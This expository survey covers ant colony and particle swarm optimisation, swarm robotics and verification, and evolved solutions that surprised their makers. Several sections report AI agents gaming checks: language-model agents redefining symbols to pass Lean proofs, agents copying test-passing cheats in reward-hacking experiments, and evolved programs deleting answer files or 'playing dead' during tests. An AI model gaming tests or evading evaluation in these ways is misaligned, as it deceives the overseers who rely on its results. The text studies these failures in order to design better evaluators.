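*Distributed Optimization by Ant Colonies* (Colorni, Dorigo and Maniezzo, 1991) was among the first papers to turn this behaviour into an algorithm. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once. Twenty cities have about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours.

In the original version, Ant System, each artificial ant builds a complete tour one city at a time. From city i, it moves to an unvisited city j with probability

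pᵢⱼ = τᵢⱼ^α · ηᵢⱼ^β / Σ τᵢₗ^α · ηᵢₗ^β

where τᵢⱼ is the amount of pheromone on the link between the two cities, ηᵢⱼ is 1 divided by the distance, and the sum covers all the cities l that the ant has not yet visited. The exponents α and β set how much pheromone and distance count. When all the ants have finished, the algorithm updates every link:

τᵢⱼ ← (1 − ρ)τᵢⱼ + Σ Q/Lₖ

The first term removes a fraction ρ of the old pheromone, as if it had evaporated. The sum covers every ant k that used the link. Lₖ is the length of that ant's whole tour, and Q is a constant, so short tours leave more pheromone than long ones.

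The smallest example has two routes from a nest to food, 10 km and 20 km long. Suppose there are ten ants, half the pheromone evaporates in each round, and Q is 2, so each ant leaves 0.2 on the short route or 0.1 on the long one. The ants ignore distance when choosing a route (α = 1, β = 0) and, for simplicity, split exactly according to the probabilities.

| | Pheromone on short route | Pheromone on long route | Chance of choosing short route |
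|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| After round 1 (5 ants on each) | 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 60% |
| After round 2 (6 short, 4 long) | 0.75 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.95 | 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9 | 68% |

If the ants also took distance into account, with β at 1, the same final trails would give the short route an 81% chance.

In a real run, the ants may split unevenly, with a 5% chance that eight or more of the ten take the long route in the first round. If exactly eight do, an ant's chance of choosing the short route falls to 41%. An average second round would bring it back to about 50%, but several unlucky rounds in a row could leave almost no pheromone on the short route.

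One successful variant, the MAX–MIN Ant System, guards against this by keeping the pheromone on every link between a lower and an upper limit. With limits of 0.1 and 1.9, for example, the chance of choosing either of the two routes is always at least 5%. In this variant, only the best ant leaves pheromone. Dorigo and colleagues report proofs of convergence for this variant and for another, Ant Colony System, but the proofs give no estimate of how quickly the algorithms find the best solution.

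### Particle swarm optimisation

James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced particle swarm optimisation in 1995, inspired by flocking birds. Each particle is a candidate solution that moves through the space of possible solutions and remembers the best position it has found. It also knows the best position that any particle in its neighbourhood has found. At each step:

v ← ωv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

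x ← x + v

Here x is the particle's position, v its velocity, p its own best position and g the neighbourhood's best. The numbers r₁ and r₂ are new random draws between 0 and 1. The other three numbers are the inertia weight ω, the pull c₁ towards the particle's own best, and the pull c₂ towards the neighbourhood's best. Harrison, Engelbrecht and Ombuki-Berman (2018) explain that these three control the balance between exploring new areas and refining known ones.

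Suppose the task is to minimise x², and a particle at x = 8 is moving away from the answer with a velocity of 1. Its own best position is 6 and the swarm's is 2. With ω at 0.73, both pulls at 1.5 and both random draws at 0.5, the new velocity is

0.73 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.5 × (6 − 8) + 1.5 × 0.5 × (2 − 8) = −5.27

The particle turns round and moves to 2.73. That is much better than its own previous best, so p becomes 2.73, while the swarm's best stays at 2.

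Early versions had no inertia weight, which amounts to setting ω at 1. Clerc and Kennedy (2002) note in *The Particle Swarm* that programmers had to limit the velocities to keep the particles under control. The reason can be seen in a simplified case where both best positions are 0 and a constant replaces the random draws, so that a single pull of strength φ acts on the particle. If φ is below 4, the particle swings back and forth without settling, and if φ is above 4, the swings grow. The real algorithm uses new random draws at every step, which can make the swings grow even when the average pull is well below 4.

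Clerc and Kennedy's remedy was to multiply the whole new velocity by a constriction factor,

χ = 2 / |2 − φ − √(φ² − 4φ)|

where φ is c₁ + c₂ and must be greater than 4. They recommended 2.05 for both pulls, so φ is 4.1 and χ is about 0.73. Starting at rest from x = 1, with the pull at its full strength of 4.1, the particle moves as follows:

| Step | Position without the factor | Position with the factor |
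|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −3.1 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | −8.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 12.3 | −0.3 |

The documentation for QuantLib.js, a finance library, shows that using the constriction factor is equivalent to choosing particular values for ω, c₁ and c₂. The recommended settings correspond to an inertia weight of 0.73 and pulls of about 1.5, as in the example above.

Riccardo Poli later derived a condition that accounts for the random draws. If the pulls are equal and the best positions stay fixed, the spread of a particle's positions settles only if c₁ + c₂ is less than 24(1 − ω²)/(7 − 5ω). For an inertia weight of 0.73, that limit is about 3.3, and the recommended pulls add up to 3.0. A swarm can meet these conditions and still settle far from the best solution.

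The choice of neighbourhood also affects the search. The introduction *Swarm Intelligence* describes a star arrangement, where every particle uses the best position found by the whole swarm, and a ring, where each uses only the best found by a small group that overlaps with others. Information about a good position spreads more slowly around a ring, so the particles have more time to explore before they gather in one place.

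*Heterogeneous Swarms* (2025) applies particle swarm optimisation to groups of language models. It optimises both the models' weights and the connections that determine which model passes its work to which. The resulting groups beat 17 alternative methods by an average of 18.5% across 12 tasks.

### Old algorithms under new names

The success of ant colony and particle swarm optimization led to many other methods named after living things, including monkeys (2008), bats (2010), grey wolves (2014), chickens (2014), walruses (2024) and octopuses (2025). Kenneth Sörensen argued in *Metaheuristics—the metaphor exposed* (2015) that such metaphors often hide a lack of new ideas. When each paper describes its method in its own terms, such as wolves or whales, readers can't easily tell whether the method is new.

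One of his examples was harmony search, a 2001 method that imitates musicians improvising. It stores good solutions, builds a new one by mixing their parts, sometimes changes a part slightly, and replaces the worst stored solution if the new one is better. Dennis Weyland showed in 2010 that this is a special case of the evolution strategies that Rechenberg and Schwefel had developed decades earlier.

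Christian Camacho-Villalón, Marco Dorigo and Thomas Stützle then compared several methods component by component. In 2019 they examined the "intelligent water drops" algorithm, in which drops carry away soil as they flow along the links between points, and later drops prefer links with less soil. Removing soil has the same effect as adding pheromone, so they concluded that the method is a form of ant colony optimisation. They later found that the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat and antlion algorithms also repackage existing ideas, mainly from particle swarms. They traced the components of cuckoo search to evolution strategies and differential evolution, and found that its original description did not match the code its authors released. Experiments with that code therefore did not test the published algorithm.

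A renamed algorithm can still work well, and these comparisons were about novelty, not usefulness. But a new name makes an algorithm harder to check, because users may not realise that existing proofs and known weaknesses apply to it. Good test scores can also mislead. Jakub Kůdela reported in 2022 that several newer methods are biased towards the centre of the search space, where many standard test problems have their best solution. Such a method can score very well without being good at searching. Moving the best solution away from the centre is a simple way to check for this bias.

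### A thousand robots

In *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm* (2014), Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal reported an experiment with 1,024 small robots called Kilobots. Each robot was about 3 cm wide, moved by vibrating on stiff legs, and exchanged infrared messages with others within about 10 cm. All of them carried the same program and a picture of the shape they were to form, such as a star or the letter K. The process worked roughly like this:

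1. The researchers placed four "seed" robots to mark where the shape should begin.
2. Every other robot worked out how many message hops it was from the seed, by adding one to the lowest number among its neighbours.
3. Robots on the outer edge of the crowd started to move, following the edge.
4. A moving robot estimated its position from its distances to robots that already knew theirs.
5. Once inside the shape, it stopped when it was about to leave the shape again, or when it reached a stopped robot with the same hop count.

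Forming a shape took about 12 hours. The researchers knew the final shape in advance, unlike with Reynolds's flocks, but they did not know which robot would end up where.

Rare faults also become common in large swarms. If each robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down during a run, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 1,024 will fail. A slow or stuck robot can block those behind it as they follow the edge, so the program enabled robots to detect and work around such problems. The finished shapes were recognisable but somewhat distorted. The experiment is strong evidence that the method tolerates ordinary faults, but a few successful runs can't rule out a rare combination of faults that stops the whole swarm.

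### Proving what a group will do

To cover every possible run, researchers have turned to formal verification, which uses logic or exhaustive computation to check a model of the system. Alan Winfield and colleagues proposed this for swarms in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2005). Their example was a group of robots that should stay in contact through short-range radios. A robot moves forward while it receives signals from enough others, turns back if it loses contact, and picks a new random direction when it regains contact.

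They described the robots in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "at some point from now on", and ○ means "at the next step". A rule for one robot could be

□(lost contact → ○ turn back)

and the requirement for the whole group could be

□◇(all robots connected)

which requires that, whatever happens, the robots always reconnect eventually. A proof would show that the group requirement follows from the rules for the individual robots and the way they move. The 2005 paper was mainly about writing such specifications, and presented proof as a possible next step.

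Clare Dixon, Winfield and colleagues took that step in 2012 with model checking, in which a program explores every situation that the model can reach. The number of situations grows quickly as robots are added. On a grid of 10 by 10 squares, with four directions to face, one robot can be in 400 situations, three robots in 64 million and four in about 26 billion. The researchers therefore checked only a few robots on small grids.

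A yes-or-no check can also be too strict. If robots choose directions at random, they could in principle choose badly for ever, so the check may fail because of an event that almost never happens. Savas Konur, Dixon and Michael Fisher calculated probabilities instead in *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012), such as how likely a swarm of food-collecting robots is to have gained energy after a certain time.

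A simple food-collecting robot can be in one of five states: resting, searching, grabbing food, carrying it home or depositing it. If a model tracks each robot separately, N robots have 5ᴺ combinations of states. If the robots are identical, it makes no difference which robot is resting and which is searching, so the model only has to count the robots in each state. That leaves (N + 4)(N + 3)(N + 2)(N + 1)/24 possibilities.

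| Robots | Combinations when tracking each robot | Possibilities when counting robots by state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 15 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1,001 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 4.6 million |
| 1,024 | a number with 716 digits | 46 billion |

The model checker then calculates how likely the swarm is to move from one set of counts to another. For example, if three robots are resting and each has a 20% chance of leaving to search in the next minute, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. By combining such steps, the checker gets a result that covers all possible runs of the model, whereas a simulation covers only a sample.

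Counting saves so much work because it ignores each robot's position. The model might use an average chance of finding food, estimated from experiments. If robots block each other at the nest entrance, that average will be wrong, and the calculated probability may be too. Someone still has to validate the model against real robots.

A result for ten robots also doesn't necessarily hold for eleven. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio gave a procedure for checking swarms of any size. As with other ways around Rice's theorem, the guarantee holds only for restricted designs. The agents must be identical and follow simple local rules.

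### Supervising groups of language-model agents

Language models now sometimes replace simple rules in swarms. *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025) describes swarm simulations in which language models control the individual members. No one can list the states of such an agent as they could for an agent with only five, so much of the recent work on supervising these groups focuses on what the agents share and what they may change.

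*Instant Software Factories* (2026) applies stigmergy to software development. Scheduled agents look for faults and post them on a shared board. Other agents write fixes, and review agents decide which changes may go into the product. A manager agent assigns tasks and adjusts schedules within a budget. Agents must check a stop switch before every write and ignore instructions in material they retrieve. The project judges success by whether changes last and reach users, which is harder to fake than the number of changes. Unless a separate run-time monitor enforces the stop switch, it works only if the agents check it reliably.

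Google DeepMind ran an experiment that showed how a shared store of work can spread a fault. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that 100 agents using the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro model worked on 71 mathematical problems. They wrote their proofs in Lean and could use a public board, private messages and a library of accepted proofs. Their instructions prohibited cheating. One agent found that it could redefine mathematical symbols inside a submission, which turned a hard problem into a trivial one. Lean correctly verified the proof of the trivial statement, and the system's other filters did not detect that the statement had changed. Because accepted proofs went straight into the library, other agents found the trick there and used it.

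The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (2026) reports that the cheating began within an hour. Without human prompting, some agents then audited suspicious proofs, warned others, organised boycotts, filed complaints and suggested repairs. The researchers conclude that groups of agents should have open, monitored channels and graduated penalties, because agents without legitimate channels may create hidden ones. The experiment supports the idea that open channels help expose cheating, but the same channels also spread it, and a single case study can't show which effect is usually stronger.

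### SwarmWorld

SwarmWorld, which Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler released in August 2026, tests whether a group of language-model agents can organise itself. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes hundreds of initially identical agents that share a simulated space, where they gather materials, build objects and write programs to control those objects. The agents can take only fixed kinds of action. A simulator then removes the agents and exposes the objects to disturbances the agents have not seen.

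The agents had no assigned roles, but some became explorers and others became builders, caretakers or coordinators. Most reuse of technology began with an agent observing an existing object rather than hearing about it from another agent, so stigmergy mattered more than conversation here. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *SwarmWorld*, quotes the researchers' description of a society with lasting local neighbourhoods, a few hubs, and some agents that connected different communities.

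Connected societies of agents produced a wider and more resilient range of technologies than the best of many searches by isolated agents, but the isolated agents were still competitive at producing the single strongest object. The researchers call this a "bounded form of swarm advantage."

The test uses the finished objects without the agents, so it can show whether the objects work even if nobody understands how the society produced them. It provides less evidence about the society itself. If the caretakers emerged on their own, a supervisor can't assume that the next run will have any, or that the group would replace one that failed.

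### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents to measure how cheating passes from agent to agent. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited tricks such as writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

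When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, with those that had passed the visible tests labelled "accepted". In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

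Those teams produced their own records, so the agents that saw a cheat might have differed in other ways from those that didn't. Vaid therefore planted records and changed one detail at a time. The effect of a single accepted cheat varied widely between models. It raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

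Agents copied cheats much less often when the record no longer marked them as "accepted", but many still cheated. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. Agents seem to treat the label as permission, but even without it, the code shows them a method that passes the test.

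Agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated more on a new problem with an empty record (70% compared with 32%). The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which suggests the extra cheating depended largely on what was still in the conversation.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid placed the original cheater but did not choose which agents would later have cheating neighbours, so this comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the planted records. The spread depends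 heavily on the task. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though the networks again contained a planted cheater.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already accepted it. In a separate experiment with unlabelled records, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat without a warning. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

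Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure honest agents' warnings reach the team before then. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and most of them began with a planted cheat, so they don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary use. They also left rejected cheats in the record, and Vaid says future work should test whether deleting them would stop the spread.

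## Evolved solutions that surprised their makers, 1990s to 2018

Evolutionary searches were already producing cheats in the 1990s, without language models and without anyone planting the cheats. The searches also produced designs that did what their makers wanted in ways nobody had considered. Both kinds of result score high, so someone has to look beyond the score to tell them apart.

### A chip that tells two tones apart

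In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved circuits directly on a chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in its memory, so changing the bits changes the circuit. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to specify (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

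The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or an external timing component, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell reacts within 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

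A genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 strings, carried the best one into each new generation, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each of the others. The evaluator played each circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and scored it by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones.

Even this simple score needed correcting. Small effects in the measurement gave some credit to circuits that merely copied the input to the output, and the search could not get past them until Thompson adjusted the formula to give them zero. An earlier score that checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold had also failed. Progress in the successful run was gradual:

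| Generation | Behaviour of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| Start | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Mostly copies the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 volts for the lower tone only |
| 2,800 | Correct for the lower tone, with rapid glitches for the higher one |
| 3,500 | Correct apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible faults |

Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000. At five seconds per candidate, that is about two weeks of testing.

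To find out which cells the final circuit needed, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, held its output constant and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. The circuit turned out to need 32 cells, several of which had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding some of these constant caused only stray pulses or a slight delay. Holding one in the bottom right corner constant severely damaged performance, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that the cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

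A circuit that relies on such effects may not work elsewhere. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range that had occurred during evolution. When he warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows on a cool evening, the output flickered briefly to the wrong value for one of the tones. These measurements show less sensitivity to temperature than Lehman and colleagues describe when they write that the circuit worked only under the specific temperature conditions in the lab. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

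The evolved circuit met its specification, which covered two tones but not other chips or temperatures. Thompson proposed widening the test by scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. He did not claim this was certain to work, since no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

Later attempts to explain the circuit only partly succeeded. Researchers found no activity in it during the high part of each input wave, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of that part, the output reflected how long it had lasted. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate components reproduced this. But the researchers showed that the high part of every wave resets the circuit's logic to the same stable state, so a fault that builds up over months of use is very unlikely. Five-second tests could not have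 settled this safety question, but the researchers did so without understanding the whole mechanism.

### The radio that should have been an oscillator

Paul Layzell also worked on evolved hardware. He wanted an oscillator (a circuit that produces a steady wave) that ran at 25,000 cycles per second. He gave the search ten transistors and programmable switches to connect them, but none of the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing. Bird and Layzell explain in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so a score based on oscillation alone could not guide the search. Layzell therefore also rewarded strong output, even if it was just noise.

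Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and their frequencies unstable. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, using tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial. The evaluator took 20 readings over two milliseconds, and the radio waves were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. Some circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

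The radio was an evaluator exploit, because it scored well without generating a wave of its own. Thompson's circuit did the intended task, so it wasn't an exploit, but it depended on conditions he had not specified. Some of Layzell's genuine oscillators also depended on unspecified conditions. When researchers replaced the transistors in a typical one with others of the same type, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a connection to 0 volts, so they stopped working without it.

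Bird and Layzell valued the radio as a new kind of sensor that the search had produced without anyone specifying it. They argue that evolving such a sensor in a simulation is practically impossible, because the programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences to include. Testing real hardware avoids simulator errors, but anything in the laboratory can then affect the result.

### An antenna that NASA could measure

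NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) needed antennas for three small satellites, each about half a metre across. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved short programs that built an antenna from commands such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated how each antenna would perform. The mission set these limits:

| Property | Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|---|
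| Gain at 40° to 80° from the antenna's axis | at least 0 dBic | At least as strong as an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions |
| Standing wave ratio when transmitting (8,470 MHz) | below 1.2 | Less than 1% of the power reflects back |
| Standing wave ratio when receiving (7,209 MHz) | below 1.5 | Less than 4% of the power reflects back |
| Mass | under 165 g | |
| Size | 15.24 cm high and wide | |

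The original score was the product of three penalties, for reflected power, errors in gain, and the number of directions in which the gain was too low, and the search minimized it. The resulting antenna had four identical arms and met every requirement. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, records that the antennas were in flight-qualification testing when the requirements changed.

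After NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, the antenna also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the ideal antenna's strength, between 0° and 40°. The four-armed design still passed verification against the old specification, but it could not meet the new requirement because its symmetry prevented it from sending any signal straight along its axis. The team switched to a single bent arm without branches, partly because branching wires had been hard to make accurately. They also changed the score to reward even coverage around the spinning satellite. Changing the software and evolving the new antenna took less than a month.

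Engineers then tested the antenna at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves so that reflections don't distort the measurements. The antenna met the revised requirements, and ST5 launched with it on 22 March 2006. Linden and colleagues call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

In *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) compare their evolved antenna with one that a contractor had designed for the same mission by conventional methods. The satellite carries one antenna on top and one underneath. On a mock-up of it, two conventional antennas achieved an efficiency of 38%, one of each achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to develop and the conventional one about five. The measurements are good evidence about these antennas, but one project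 can't show that evolution usually beats antenna designers.

The ST5 antenna's shape was as strange as the workings of Thompson's circuit, but the antenna was much easier to approve. Its requirements covered the frequencies and directions it would use, its shape would not change after testing, and the chamber measurements did not depend on the simulator. If the search had exploited an error in the simulator, the measured gain would probably have differed from the predicted gain.

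### Parasites and organisms that "played dead"

The biologist Tom Ray built Tierra in 1990 to watch evolution without a goal, so it had no fitness function. Its "organisms" were short programs that copied themselves in a computer's memory, occasionally with mistakes. The system removed the oldest programs and those that caused the most errors. Ray expected that adjusting it might take years, but according to Lehman and colleagues, complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

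The most famous result was parasites. A Tierra program finds its next block of instructions by searching for a matching pattern of code, and Ray's system let it find that pattern in a neighbour's code as well as its own. A program that lost its copying instructions could therefore still reproduce by running a neighbour's. These parasites needed less processing time to reproduce because they had less code to copy. Some programs became immune when their patterns no longer matched the parasites', and parasites with new patterns got around the immunity. Later, "hyper-parasites" captured the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves. Ray had not planned any of these steps, though each followed from his rules.

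Avida is a similar, later system in which programs run faster if they perform certain computing tasks. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, wanted to study how organisms come to tolerate harmful mutations, so he needed to stop the programs from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment. He deleted any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent.

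Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped reproducing when they received those inputs passed the test, then reproduced quickly when they returned to the main population. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator. The behaviour could spread without any organism being aware of the test. Deleting every mutant that reproduced quickly during the test left only mutants that were always slow and mutants that were slow only during the test, and the second group had more offspring.

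Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main population. This helped, but some organisms began performing the rewarded tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test, and if it survived, it could still benefit from the task later. Even with ten independent tests, about one in 1,000 such mutants would have survived, and one can be enough because it reproduces.

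Ofria succeeded when he stopped relying on the separate test. He instead tracked reproduction rates along each family line in the main population and removed any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors. This measured the behaviour he cared about where it occurred, much as a run-time monitor does. Testing a system before release has the same weakness as Ofria's test environment if the system keeps adapting, because selection can act on any difference between the test and normal use.

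### Ninety stories and what they can't show

Researchers used to pass on stories of surprising evolved solutions mainly by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They published 32 anecdotes in four categories, drawn from the work of more than 50 researchers.

*Misspecified fitness functions* reward something other than the intended result. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump, so he scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers instead. He then scored each creature by how high the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This time the search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which raised the score nearly tenfold without a jump.

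*Unintended debugging* covers solutions that exploit faults in software or hardware. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They applied so much force that its value was too large for the computer to store and wrapped round to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot.

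Other solutions exceeded expectations legitimately. Babak Hodjat's system had to learn a multiplexer, which uses some of its inputs to choose which other input to pass on. It produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The researchers suspected a scoring error, but when they tested one solution on every possible input, it was always correct. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system applied them.

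The last category, *convergence with biology*, includes Tierra's parasites and a swimming creature with a tiny, useless fin on its back. The fin started as a large block. Mutation could not delete body parts, so evolution shrank the block and moved it out of the way, leaving something like the remnants of organs in some animals.

The collection shows that these things can happen in many systems. Lehman and colleagues also conclude that surprise is common. They may be right, but the collection can't establish this because nobody counted the experiments without a surprise. Ninety stories could come from a few hundred experiments or from a hundred thousand. Researchers chose what to submit, and the editors picked the "greatest hits", which favours striking cases. But journals usually report only the final, successful version of an experiment, so many surprises have probably gone unrecorded.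 Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to measure how often they are surprised.

Experiments that report all their runs give a better idea of how often a result occurs, though only for one system at a time. Examples include Layzell's 20 runs and a study by Richard Lenski and colleagues in Avida, in which about half of the populations evolved the ability to tell whether two numbers are equal. Each successful population used a different program, with between 17 and 43 instructions. In two cases, an earlier mutation had halved the organism's fitness. Someone repeating the experiment could therefore expect success about half the time, but could not predict which program would appear.

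### How weak tests pass bad repairs

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, shows how a search can satisfy tests without doing what they were meant to check. A user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, and GenProg changes the program and scores each version by how many tests it passes. Programmers write such tests expecting a human to make the repair, and rarely think to rule out repairs that no human would offer.

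MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

A simplified example shows what stronger tests would catch. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 2, and each check is added to the ones before it:

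| Program | Output | In order? | Same length as the input? | Same numbers as the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | empty | pass | fail | fail |
| Returns a zero for each number | 0, 0, 0 | pass | pass | fail |
| Always returns 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | pass | pass | pass |
| Sorts the numbers | 1, 2, 3 | pass | pass | pass |

The last check describes sorting completely, but the third program passes because there is only one test input. It would fail on 5, 4, 9. A good evaluator therefore needs a complete description of a correct answer and inputs that a candidate can't have memorised.

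An evolved solution can rely on a hidden pattern in its inputs instead of learning the intended task. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved small neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some did very well while ignoring almost everything they sensed, because food and poison were presented alternately and a network could succeed by reversing its last choice. The experimenters fixed this by presenting the objects in random order.

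In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and because the evaluator gave full marks when there was nothing to compare, every other candidate got full marks too. To prevent this, the evaluator has to keep its answers where candidates can't reach them and treat a missing file as a failure. Adding test cases would not have helped if candidates could delete those answers too.

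A third project limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop runaway calculations. GenProg evolved programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. A limit on total elapsed time would have stopped them.

Lehman and colleagues report that in all three cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. They advise researchers to look for loopholes as an opponent would, and to watch how simulated solutions behave rather than rely on the score.

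Fixing one flaw in a model doesn't show that it has no others. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had checked thoroughly. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

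## Flight controllers that learn in the air, 1970s to 2026

Tests before take-off can't cover everything a flight controller may learn in the air. Control theorists tried to solve this by proving that a controller would stay stable whatever it learned, and by the end of the 1970s they had proofs for several designs.

### How a stability proof works

Suppose an aircraft's roll rate x changes according to

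ẋ = ax + u

where ẋ is the rate of change of x, u is the control input, and a is a constant the designer doesn't know. If a is positive, the aircraft is unstable, because any roll makes itself faster. The designer wants the aircraft to behave like a reference model,

ẋₘ = −2xₘ + 2r

where r is the pilot's command. With a known, the control u = −2x + 2r − ax would do this exactly. An adaptive controller replaces a with an adjustable estimate θ:

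u = −2x + 2r − θx

The error is e = x − xₘ. Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives the error equation:

ė = −2e + (a − θ)x

The first term shrinks the error. The second comes from the wrong estimate and can push the error either way.

The proof needs a single quantity that includes both the error and the mistake in the estimate, and that never rises. Such a quantity is a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Here it is

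V = ½e² + (a − θ)²/(2γ)

where γ is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. Using the error equation, its rate of change is

V̇ = −2e² + (a − θ)(ex − θ̇/γ)

Nobody knows a − θ, but the designer can make the last bracket zero by choosing the adjustment law

θ̇ = γex

That leaves V̇ = −2e², which is never positive. Since V can't rise and ½e² is part of V, the error can never exceed √(2V₀), where V₀ is the starting value of V. If a is 3, θ starts at 1, e starts at 0 and γ is 2, then V₀ is 1 and the error stays below 1.42.

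The error can grow for a while within that limit. When e is 0.5, x is 1 and θ has reached 1.5, the error is growing by 0.5 per second. But θ is moving towards 3 at 1 per second, and the estimate improves enough to outweigh the growing error, so V falls. If the commands stay bounded, the error eventually shrinks to zero. The estimate may never reach 3, because it changes only while there is an error and the aircraft is rolling.

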